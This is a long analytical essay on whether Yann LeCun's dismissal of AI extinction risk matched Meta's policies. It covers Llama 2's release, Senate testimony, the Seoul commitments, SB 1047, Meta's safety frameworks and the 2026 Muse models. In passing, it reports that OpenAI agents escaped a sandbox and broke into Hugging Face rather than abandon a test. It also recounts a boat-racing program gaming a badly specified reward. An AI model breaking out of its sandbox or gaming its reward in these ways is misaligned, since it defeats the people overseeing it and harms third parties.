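LeCun said at VivaTech in 2026 that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to open-source Llama 2, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had argued vehemently for it. According to French Tech Journal, he recalled that Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

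Goldman had published a similar account in November 2024. Researchers and companies who wanted to use the leaked model wrote directly to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and LeCun, and their requests led to weekly calls about what to do next. Goldman names Pineau as LeCun's ally and does not say which side Bosworth took. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something customers were used to getting free, and what would happen if someone used the model for hacking.

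The two accounts are not fully independent, because LeCun was also Goldman's source for the final decision. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." But Al-Dahle separately told Goldman that Zuckerberg had spoken to everybody who was "either for, anti, or in the middle". This is good evidence that Meta's leaders had a real argument and that Zuckerberg settled it, but it is less clear how much LeCun's arguments influenced him.

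Zuckerberg had reasons of his own for wanting open models. Apple and Google had long been able to restrict Meta's apps through their app stores, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI as well. LeCun told Thompson that he was "a vocal advocate within the company" for opening Llama but not the only one, and that Facebook was already releasing software openly before he arrived.

Still, LeCun's access to Zuckerberg mattered, because Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's voting shares. Anyone who convinced him did not need to win over the legal department or have a large staff. But this kind of influence lasts only as long as the person in charge agrees.

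Meta's executives do not argue about human extinction in either account. They worried about lawsuits, regulators, hackers and lost revenue, and LeCun and Pineau answered that openness would help Meta catch up faster and at lower cost. The release of Llama 2 is therefore not proof that Meta had examined and accepted LeCun's arguments about existential risk.

### No technical influence on Llama

In May 2026 Unsupervised Learning summarized LeCun as saying that he had "zero technical influence on Llama, contrary to public narrative". This is compatible with his account of Llama 2, since he could argue for releasing a model without having designed it. His interview with Fridman is also consistent with it. Asked about future versions of Llama, he hoped they would eventually be able to plan and understand the world, but about when his research would reach them, he said, "I don't know. I can't tell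 you."

When LeCun told Fridman that AI would be submissive to people because "this is the way we're going to build them", he was predicting what engineers in general would do. He did not decide how Meta built its main AI product, a language model, which was the kind of system he considered uncontrollable. His words could still sound like a company plan, because Fridman took him to be the head of Meta AI.

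He had more influence on research. French Tech Journal reports that Zuckerberg and Bosworth supported FAIR's work on world models, which Pineau led until she left. Meta also used his preferred name for its long-term goal. According to Goldman, the company said "advanced machine intelligence" where others said AGI, and Pineau said in 2024 that Meta had a "real road map" for creating it.

### Whom he meant by "we"

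LeCun moved between several roles in his 2024 conversation with Fridman, often without saying so. When he described failed attempts to learn from video, "we" meant his colleagues at FAIR. When Fridman asked how Meta could afford to give Llama away, LeCun used "we" for Meta as he explained its strategy: "We already have a huge user base and customer base". He also mentioned Metamate, an assistant that answers Meta employees' questions about the company.

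LeCun's jobs at NYU and Meta overlapped even when he tried to separate them. At another point he said he was working with researchers at Berkeley on some grants "with my NYU hat", then added that the Berkeley laboratory was also associated with Meta.

In the chapter on doomers, "we" usually means the people who will build AI, or humanity as a whole. LeCun does not mention Meta there, and neither he nor Fridman says whether the company shares his opinion. In his introduction, Fridman credited "he and Meta AI" with supporting open source but described the criticism of people who fear an existential threat as LeCun's alone, though he may not have intended the distinction.

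LeCun came closest to a disclaimer in his interview with Thompson, 16 months later. Thompson acknowledged that LeCun was not in charge of Meta's products, then asked whether the rest of the company shared his philosophy or whether it was just his own belief. LeCun said his title could be "very confusing". He did not build products but had "a bit of input on strategy", mostly for the long term. He was clear about his authority, but the question was about products such as artificial friends, so the audience did not learn whether Meta agreed with him about extinction.

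Journalists added to the confusion about his role. In 2022 The Decoder reported that LeCun would continue to head FAIR, although he had given up the directorship four years earlier. The New York Times called the laboratory's researchers in Paris "Dr. LeCun's scientists". Siegler wrote in 2025 that he had been "Meta's face of AI" until the company recruited Wang. Small (2026), *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, gave his correct title in the article but not in the headline.

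"Face of AI" is probably the most accurate of these descriptions, because it describes how the public saw him. LeCun was a vice president with access to the chief executive, so the other labels had some basis, but they could lead a reader to think he had the power to put his ideas about AI safety into practice.

### Did Meta use him or just put up with him?

Meta may have valued LeCun partly because he could make its case in public. The company wanted to give its models away, and it was useful to have a Turing Award winner say that AI would not wipe out humanity. In early June 2023, two senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticize the release of the first Llama. Later that month, LeCun argued at the Munk Debate that AI did not pose an existential threat, and in July Meta released Llama 2.

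The timing was convenient for Meta, but it does not show that anyone there asked him to speak. He had been dismissing fears of rebellious machines since at least 2019, before Llama existed.

His job description is a better clue, but reports of it conflict. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* reports that in 2018 LeCun listed "external evangelism" among the duties of his new post, along with scientific direction and AI strategy. Quartz reports that he was happy to give up the role of evangelist, among other things. If he kept it, at least some of his public speaking was part of his job, though he may have been free to choose what he said.

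The other possibility is that Meta hired an independent-minded professor and accepted the consequences. LeCun saw himself as independent. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* takes its title from a remark he made to the Financial Times as he left Meta.

He also said things that a company would be unlikely to ask its spokesman to say. While Meta was spending billions of dollars on Llama, he was telling interviewers that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, though he usually softened the criticism by adding that they made useful products. In 2025 he kept promoting open source even though, as Quartz noted, Zuckerberg's memo on superintelligence did not mention it.

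LeCun paid some attention to his employer's interests. Siegler noticed that he was "much more of a company man" on Threads, which Meta owns, than on X. On Threads he shared Zuckerberg's announcement about superintelligence with the comment "Big plans", while on X he kept reposting messages in favor of open-source AI. He may have felt some pressure, or he may just have been polite.

Both explanations could be true. Meta could benefit from what LeCun said without telling him to say it, and his willingness to criticize language models made him more credible when he defended open ones. His opinions about extinction and openness suited the company for most of this period, so it had little reason to restrain him. His criticism of language models is more revealing because it was inconvenient for Meta. The company allowed it for years, which favors the view that it tolerated him.

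Records from Meta's communications department would be stronger evidence. They might show who arranged the interviews, whether anyone gave LeCun points to make about existential risk, and whether anyone complained afterwards. He would look much more like a spokesman if staff had asked him to attack the doomers before the release of Llama 2, and much more independent if he had kept criticizing language models without penalty after they asked him to stop.

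It would also help to know how Meta treated senior researchers who disagreed with LeCun, including whether it would have let one of them say on a popular podcast that AI might cause human extinction. If so, LeCun's freedom to speak would look like a general policy; otherwise, it would seem to have depended on his reaching conclusions the company liked.

His interviews since leaving Meta are less useful for this purpose. He still makes the same arguments about extinction and open models, which is good evidence that he believed them all along. But he could have been sincere and still have served as a spokesman, since a company would naturally prefer a sincere one.

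## Did Meta's official policy match what he said?

Meta's official policy mostly matched LeCun's views on open models and regulation, but the company took some risks more seriously than he did. In May 2024 it promised governments not to develop any model whose severe risks it could not keep within limits. In February 2025 it published a list of catastrophes that AI might help cause, and half of them involved biological and chemical weapons, a risk LeCun considered inflated. The list did not include AI escaping human control, the danger he had dismissed for years.

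### Speaking for Meta in the Senate

LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023 as Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies", but he described and defended the company's policies. He wrote that Meta thought it better to develop AI openly than to leave it to a handful of companies behind closed doors.

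He was more moderate than on podcasts. He wrote that not every model "can or should be open sourced" and that proprietary models also had a role. He did not mention human extinction.

LeCun also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies had made to the White House that July. The companies had agreed to test their models before release and to pay attention to weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Self-copying matters mostly to people who fear that a machine could escape human control, so LeCun was endorsing a promise to check for something close to the danger he had ridiculed. But self-copying was only one item in a long list, and he did not mention it.

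Senator Jon Ossoff then asked LeCun in person whether he wanted the law to require open models, according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). LeCun said the law should neither require them nor regulate them out of existence. He also said that openness makes basic AI technology safe, and that this was what he argued for "personally and also Meta's policy". This is the clearest evidence that he was speaking for the company on openness and safety.

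LeCun was more careful about legislation. Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta could support a bill requiring companies to test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun said the bill's basic principles fitted his own thinking and Meta's, then offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues who handled legislation. He made similar offers when senators asked about the government's accountability for its use of AI and about publishers' legal liability.

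The committee also briefly discussed loss of control. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, described a boat-racing program that learned to score points by crashing its boat, because its programmers had specified the reward badly. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, called this one step away from HAL 9000 and asked whether the public should trust companies to do all the testing themselves. LeCun answered, "That's why we have regulations," and gave medical software and driver assistance as examples. He then described objective-driven AI, which he presented as research he and others were doing, but he did not say what Meta would do if one of its models behaved like the boat-racing program.

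He said that people independent of Llama 2's designers had spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content, and that Meta had a whole group, called Responsible AI, for this kind of work. Two months later Meta broke up that group and moved most of its members to the generative AI team. The testing could continue there, but probably with less independence from the people building the products.

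Meta repeated the case for openness in a submission to the NTIA in March 2024, the month of LeCun's third interview with Fridman. Meta (2024) argued that open models let developers build things that would otherwise cost too much, and said that US government departments were already building tools on Llama 2.

### The promise at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies went further. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to:

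- assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with specific examples;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

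The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. But they apply to building a model as well as releasing it, which goes beyond the product regulation LeCun favored.

In March LeCun had told Fridman that AI did not need "specific provisions" to make it safe, but Meta had now promised several. The two positions partly overlap. LeCun had predicted before the Munk Debate that people would not build AI they could not make safe, and Meta made a similar promise at Seoul. They differed more about timing, because Meta had to decide in advance what would be too dangerous, while LeCun thought it was too early to ask.

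Meta's public comment on the agreement still sounded like LeCun's arguments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote about Llama 3, new safety tools and the importance of "democratizing access", but did not mention the thresholds or the promise to halt.

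### Opposing California's safety bill

That summer, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made some similar promises legally binding. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a model committing crimes with little human supervision.

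Meta opposed California state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a five-page letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president. Sherman said Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but objected that the bill would require companies "to meet standards that don't exist" and would place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

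Sherman was right that researchers had no settled way to measure these risks, yet Meta had just promised in Seoul to set thresholds for them anyway. Meta was willing to judge its own models under that uncertainty, but it did not want the state to enforce those judgments.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers. Those protections matter to LeCun's argument that people would find and correct early mistakes, because employees may be the first to see such mistakes.

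LeCun also campaigned against the bill. He argued on X that it rested on an illusion of existential risk, whereas Sherman accepted its aim and criticized its method. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Afterwards, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, named LeCun among the people who were "instrumental in defeating the bill".

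Zuckerberg came closer to LeCun's view in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay Meta published that July. He wrote of "science fiction scenarios" and mentioned the fear that models might copy themselves or harm humanity while pursuing a goal. He thought open models would be less likely to cause such unintended harms because more people could examine them. He also expected large institutions with powerful AI to keep smaller bad actors in check, much as LeCun expected good AI to police bad AI. But the essay gave Meta no new duties, and six months later the company published a more cautious document.

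### The catastrophes Meta planned for

As promised, Meta published a safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in Paris. The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) applied to future models at least as capable as the best then available. It started from six outcomes Meta wanted to prevent and identified the abilities a model would need to help someone cause them.

| Area | Outcome | What the model might do |
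|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An automated break-in to a well-protected company network | Carry out the whole attack much faster or more cheaply than hired criminals |
| Cyber | Attacks on popular software through unknown flaws, before defenders can fix them | Find flaws that would take experts a month or more |
| Cyber | Widespread economic damage from scams | Run a long scam from first contact to moving the money |
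| Chemical and biological | The spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Help small groups carry out complex laboratory work |
| Biological | The spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people | Help a well-funded group produce one |
| Biological | New weapons with novel capabilities | Greatly speed up their development |

Meta included an outcome only if it met four conditions. Testers had to be able to simulate a plausible path to it. The harm had to be catastrophic, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to put right.

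The condition about existing tools closely resembles LeCun's argument that language models add nothing to what a search engine and a library already provide. But he treated that as a reason not to worry, while Meta planned to ask whether it was true of future models. Meta also planned to check whether a model could help unskilled people carry out laboratory procedures, the step LeCun considered the real obstacle to making a weapon.

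Meta stressed that its existing models could not cause any of these outcomes, so the framework did not contradict what LeCun had told Fridman about the models of 2024. But it committed the company to preparing for the possibility that later models could cause them.

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", given the company's campaign for open-source AI. The group also thought Meta's framework left out important risks and was ambiguous in places.

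### What would make Meta stop

Meta divided models into three levels of risk:

| Level | Effect of the model | Who may use it | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" at least one of the threat scenarios, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | A few experts | Stop development |
| High | It would give significant help with a scenario but not make it possible | A core research team | Withhold the model and reduce the risk to moderate |
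| Moderate | It would not give significant help | Depends on the planned release | It may release the model, with suitable safeguards |

The rule for the critical level is less absolute than "stop development" suggests. If a model seems to reach it, Meta follows these steps:

1. It pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
2. It checks whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe, since a threat scenario covers only an essential part of the path to it.
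3. If it finds another obstacle, it adds a new scenario to the framework and assesses the model again. The model may then drop to high risk, so development can resume.
4. If it finds no other obstacle, it does not develop the model further until it has adequate safeguards.

Development can therefore resume without any change to the model. That may be sensible if, for example, a weapon would also require a material that is hard to obtain. But Meta itself decides whether the obstacle is strong enough, and it would have spent a great deal on the model by then.

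The phrase "uniquely enable" also limits the rule. Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own was below the critical level because people could use the other's. LeCun had defended Llama with similar reasoning. If rivals copy new abilities as quickly as he expected, a model might not stay unique for long.

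A similar problem affects the high level. Meta would measure how much help a model gives by comparing the model's users with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by five percentage points over the best earlier model, and Meta considers five points insignificant. After ten releases, the chance could have risen from 5% to 55% without any release counting as a significant increase. Meta could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, but the framework does not require it to.

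Meta gave no figure for a significant increase. It said the science of testing was too immature for one, and left the final decision to senior managers advised by experts, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Meta had broken its own rule. The framework still constrains Meta, because an employee or a government can ask the company to explain how it judged a model.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical reading on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds Meta's thresholds for cyberattacks very high and its proposed safeguards unpromising. Meta's examples include fine-tuning, filtering misuse, blocking some countries and releasing a model in stages, most of which do little once anyone can download the weights. If Meta applied its own thresholds strictly, it might have to keep a dangerous model closed even though a company that sells access through its own servers could release a similar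 one.

### The missing risk

Meta described all the scenarios in its framework in terms of what people might do with a model, so none of them involves a model acting against its users' wishes. Meta mentioned deception only as a possible cause of unreliable test results, and automated AI research only as something that could make models more capable.

Meta did not explain why it left out loss of control, but it said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. That reasoning is close to LeCun's argument that it was too early to worry about machines nobody knew how to build. The similarity does not prove that he influenced the document. It also does not prove that Meta had concluded the danger was imaginary, since the company said it might add entirely new kinds of risk.

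The framework could still have caught part of the problem, because a model that can break into a protected network for a criminal can also do so without one. Testing for that ability would show engineers what the model could do, but not whether it would do it on its own.

But Meta's main response to a high-risk model was to keep it inside the company, which does more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. Meta's rules allowed engineers to keep testing a high-risk model internally, where it might escape from a badly designed sandbox, as OpenAI's unreleased model did before the Hugging Face attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a later version, includes loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk.

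### Refusing the European code

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help AI companies comply with its AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta had planned for much of the first two but had no thresholds for harmful manipulation or loss of control.

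Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg as head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code. He said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta still had to obey the Act and was refusing only one way of complying with it.

Kaplan's decision fitted LeCun's long-standing objection to rules on AI development. But Kaplan criticized the code's legal scope and did not argue that the risks it addressed were imaginary. LeCun had testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that some of the European law's principles were probably good ideas and that European startups objected to the details, but that he knew too little about it to say more.

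At Seoul, Meta had agreed to limits that it could define for itself. Signing the European code would have required it to assess risks chosen by others, including the one it had left out of its own framework.

### Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence

Less than two weeks later, on 30 July, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence gave individuals more power or replaced much of society.

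That same month, LeCun told Thompson that it would take at least five years just to get on a good path to human-level AI. He and Zuckerberg could not easily both be right. Zuckerberg did not say that language models alone would produce superintelligence, so LeCun could still hope that Meta would use his designs. But Meta already saw its systems improving themselves, so it had less reason to assume it would have the decades that jet engine makers had to correct mistakes.

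Zuckerberg was also more cautious about openness than he had been a year earlier. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Both he and LeCun had accepted limits on openness before. Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would not release a model if doing so seemed irresponsible, and LeCun had told the Senate that some models should stay closed. In the letter, though, Zuckerberg made this caution central to Meta's plans for its most powerful AI.

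Zuckerberg and LeCun still shared a political ideal. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence to help with their own goals, and criticized other companies for wanting to direct superintelligence centrally. LeCun didn't want a few companies to control people's AI assistants. But if Meta kept its best models closed, its users would depend on a single company for their AI, a danger LeCun thought open weights would prevent.

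### Where they agreed and where they did not

The documents support him on some subjects much more than on others:

| Subject | LeCun's view | Meta's official position |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Openness makes AI safer | Agreed, with growing caution by July 2025 |
| Regulation | Regulate products, not research | Mostly agreed, and opposed SB 1047 and the EU code |
| Language models | They cannot really plan | Prepared for models that could carry out long plans |
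| Superintelligence | Many years away | "Now in sight" |
| Catastrophic misuse | Language models add little to a library | Set thresholds for withholding or halting models |
| Loss of control | No serious threat of extinction | Not among the risks in its 2025 framework |

Meta's policy also differed from LeCun's view of planning, though only in its technical details. Meta wrote that a model would need to be capable of "long term multi-step planning & execution" to run a scam from start to finish. LeCun had told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that language models could not plan. Meta did not claim that its models already had this ability, but its main models were language models, so preparing for it meant taking seriously a possibility that LeCun dismissed.

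LeCun and Meta's agreement on regulation also needs a qualification, because Meta's own framework let it halt a model's development before anybody had used it. That policy makes sense for a company that trusts itself more than regulators, but by adopting it Meta conceded that some dangers begin before release.

Meta took no position on human extinction in either the framework or Zuckerberg's letter. LeCun could fairly claim to speak for the company when he defended open models, but these documents do not show that he spoke for it when he called fears of extinction preposterous.

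## What happened to his message, and Meta's, after he left?

LeCun kept making the same arguments after he left Meta at the end of 2025, but he attacked his opponents more personally. Meta's position changed more. In April 2026 the company replaced Llama with a closed model and added loss of control to the catastrophes it plans for. By October it was releasing open weights again, though not for its best models, and Mark Zuckerberg had drafted a safety agreement for the American AI industry.

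### The reorganization of 2025

The trouble began with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the benchmark results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. If a company tunes one version for conversation and another for mathematics, then reports the best score of each, no single released model achieves all the reported scores.

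At the time, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, had denied a more serious charge, writing on X that the company had not trained its models on the test questions. Meta had also disclosed that one prominent score came from an experimental chat version. Neither statement contradicts LeCun, who did not accuse anyone of training on the test questions.

LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun lost influence in the same reorganization, so he is not a neutral witness, but Zuckerberg's next moves fit his account. In June Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, where a small group called TBD Lab would build the most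 advanced models.

LeCun now reported to Wang instead of Chris Cox, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new unit. LeCun kept his title, so Meta had two chief scientists for AI, and Zhao was the one working on its main models.

In October Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI division, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and start a company, and he confirmed it on LinkedIn a week later.

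### Why he said he left

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg and three other executives when he announced his departure, and wrote that his research could have a broader impact if he pursued it independently, since many of its uses lay outside Meta's business. But the article also cites a Bloomberg report that he had struggled to get money for basic research while Meta spent billions on new projects and recruits, and it adds that Meta had tightened its control over what FAIR's researchers could publish.

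He was much blunter with the Financial Times in January 2026. He called Wang "inexperienced" and said Wang did not know how research works or what researchers find attractive. He said the company's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they had put all their faith in large language models. He said FAIR had offered the product teams new ideas, but the teams chose what was safe and proven. He also said that staying had become "politically difficult".

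At VivaTech in June, LeCun gave a calmer account of why he left. French Tech Journal reports that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organization, and that FAIR was then drawn into the new lab's short-term goals. LeCun decided to leave when there was talk of restricting publications. He said he was not bitter and was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth.

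These accounts vary in tone, but they agree that long-term research had lost out to language models. The limits on publishing also broke one of the conditions LeCun set in 2013 when he agreed to found the laboratory.

LeCun left Meta over which research it should pay for, and none of his reasons concerned existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun came closest to describing pressure on his public statements when he told the Financial Times he was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him to stop calling language models a dead end. This was a guess, and he did not say that anyone had told him to stop. He did not mention any pressure over his views on extinction.

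### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is building world models based on V-JEPA, the video system he developed at Meta. It is headquartered in Paris and has an office in New York. LeCun is executive chairman rather than chief executive because he considers himself "too disorganized" and too old to run a company day to day. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health technology company Nabla.

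Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that LeCun's company was seeking €500 million before it launched. By March 2026 it had raised about $1 billion. Meta planned to be a partner but not an investor. Nabla will get the technology first and hopes to use it in medical systems that American regulators could certify. One of the earliest uses of LeCun's design may therefore have to pass an outside safety review, as jet engines do.

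He told the Financial Times that early "baby" versions would be ready within a year and full-scale systems a few years later. This timetable affects an argument he made on X in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, he wrote that before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people, researchers needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. AMI Labs exists to produce that design. If it succeeds on schedule, by his own reasoning researchers should soon start working on control.

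LeCun also has money at stake now, because his company is worth more if language models turn out to be a dead end than if they keep improving. In May 2026 he told Axios that people shouldn't listen to chief executives about AI, because executives gain from making their own products sound powerful, according to Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. The same caution applies to LeCun when he criticizes his competitors' products, since he is an executive chairman himself.

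LeCun held his opinion of language models for years while Meta was paying him and spending billions on them, so his financial interest does not explain where the opinion came from. That interest could still make him slower to give it up, since a concession about language models could now cost his investors money. His warnings about safety now have commercial value too, because they also promote an alternative to language models. When he told Swisher in 2024 that language models were to some extent intrinsically unsafe, he was criticizing his employer's main AI product.

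### The same arguments without the title

Three interviews from 2026 show little change in what LeCun said about extinction after he left Meta. If Meta had been shaping what he said, his message might have changed more.

The first was the Axios interview in May, in which he advised high school students frightened by talk of lost jobs and extinction to go to college anyway. He argued that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions, which also gave people tools that made them more efficient. History is a reasonable guide to how new tools affect employment but a poor guide to extinction, because the people who worry about extinction fear a machine that acts on its own, which no steam engine or computer of the past could do.

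Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun said badly designed sandboxes were to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini notes that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had similarly held OpenAI's management responsible.

On 12 October he spoke in Seoul, shortly after Amodei and Sam Altman had raised the possibility of slowing AI development. 박 reports that he opposed a slowdown and called an AI takeover science fiction. He said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity; he thinks it only replays existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He added that an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule over people, because progress comes gradually and in many areas. This argument about gradual progress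 is almost the same as the first one he gave Fridman in March 2024.

LeCun makes his arguments just as readily without Meta, so Meta did not need to supply them. But his departure is a weaker test of this than it might seem, because a slowdown or strict new rules could hurt AMI Labs as well as Meta, which gives him the same interest in opposing them. Also, few people who have defended a position in public for seven years abandon it when they change jobs.

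### "Deluded" and "crazy"

The way he talked about the people who disagree with him did change. In 2024 he told Fridman that the doomers' assumptions were mostly false, and in his interview with Swisher he called Hinton and Yoshua Bengio good friends. In the Fortune interview of October 2026 he called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy".

He also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. He called it "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said that paranoia leads its followers in AI companies to make bad decisions. As evidence of Amodei's ties to the movement, he pointed to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk.

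Forlini reports that Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, though he and many of Anthropic's early employees are known to sympathize with the movement's ideas. Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Amodei has also denied wanting to make open models illegal, which was LeCun's other main charge against him.

The family connection is real, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. People with an agenda can be right, and LeCun has one too. He would also need a different explanation for why Hinton and Bengio reached similar conclusions after decades in his field.

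LeCun has given several accounts of why company leaders issue these warnings, and they are hard to reconcile. In May he said chief executives exaggerate what AI can do to help sell their products. In October he called Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He has also accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get rival open models banned. Deliberate exaggeration is also different from delusion, since a deluded person believes what he says. LeCun is not necessarily contradicting himself, because the May remark was mostly about jobs and people can have mixed motives. But none of these explanations addresses the reasons Amodei gives for his warnings.

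LeCun also told Forlini that "apparently people are having mental issues". The Financial Times had reported that some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at leading AI companies had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Their distress shows that they believe what they say, which counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing, but it is not evidence of whether the warnings are right.

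### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta released Muse Spark, its first major model after LeCun's departure, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes it as a closed model and a change from the company's earlier open-source strategy. The model also extends the approach LeCun had called a dead end. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as a reasoning model that can use tools, handle images and coordinate several agents. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said new methods had let it match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

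At VivaTech that June, the journalist Steven Levy said people no longer saw Meta as the company carrying the torch for open source. LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch," referring to the free software Meta had developed.

Two months later Meta partly reversed course:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | Open |
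| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits on commercial use |

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported the August release and a promise to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta was less forthcoming when Muse Spark 1.3 came out. In October the company released its best models and its best open model three days apart. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the two Wonder models its "most capable", and people can use them only through Meta's own services.

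Meta says it trained the Wonder models to keep working toward a difficult goal, try other approaches and get past obstacles. OpenAI's agents showed a dangerous form of this persistence when they broke into Hugging Face rather than give up on their test. Meta says its models ask for clarification when they need it and check with the user before important actions. Those habits would serve as guardrails, but they come from training. LeCun has argued that trained behavior can fail in unfamiliar situations.

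Meta's open model has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and said it had met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published the detailed results with the model but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it will be too late to recall the weights.

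Meta's openness did not depend on LeCun working there. Zuckerberg began to sound more cautious about it in July 2025, while LeCun was still at the company, and returned to openness eight months after LeCun left. Competition is a better explanation. Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models, and The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reports that Zuckerberg stressed American leadership when he explained his plans in August.

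### Loss of control joins the list

On the day it released Muse Spark, Meta replaced the safety framework it had published in February 2025. It announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new Advanced AI Scaling Framework covers "catastrophic risks in three areas": chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta also began publishing safety reports on its advanced models.

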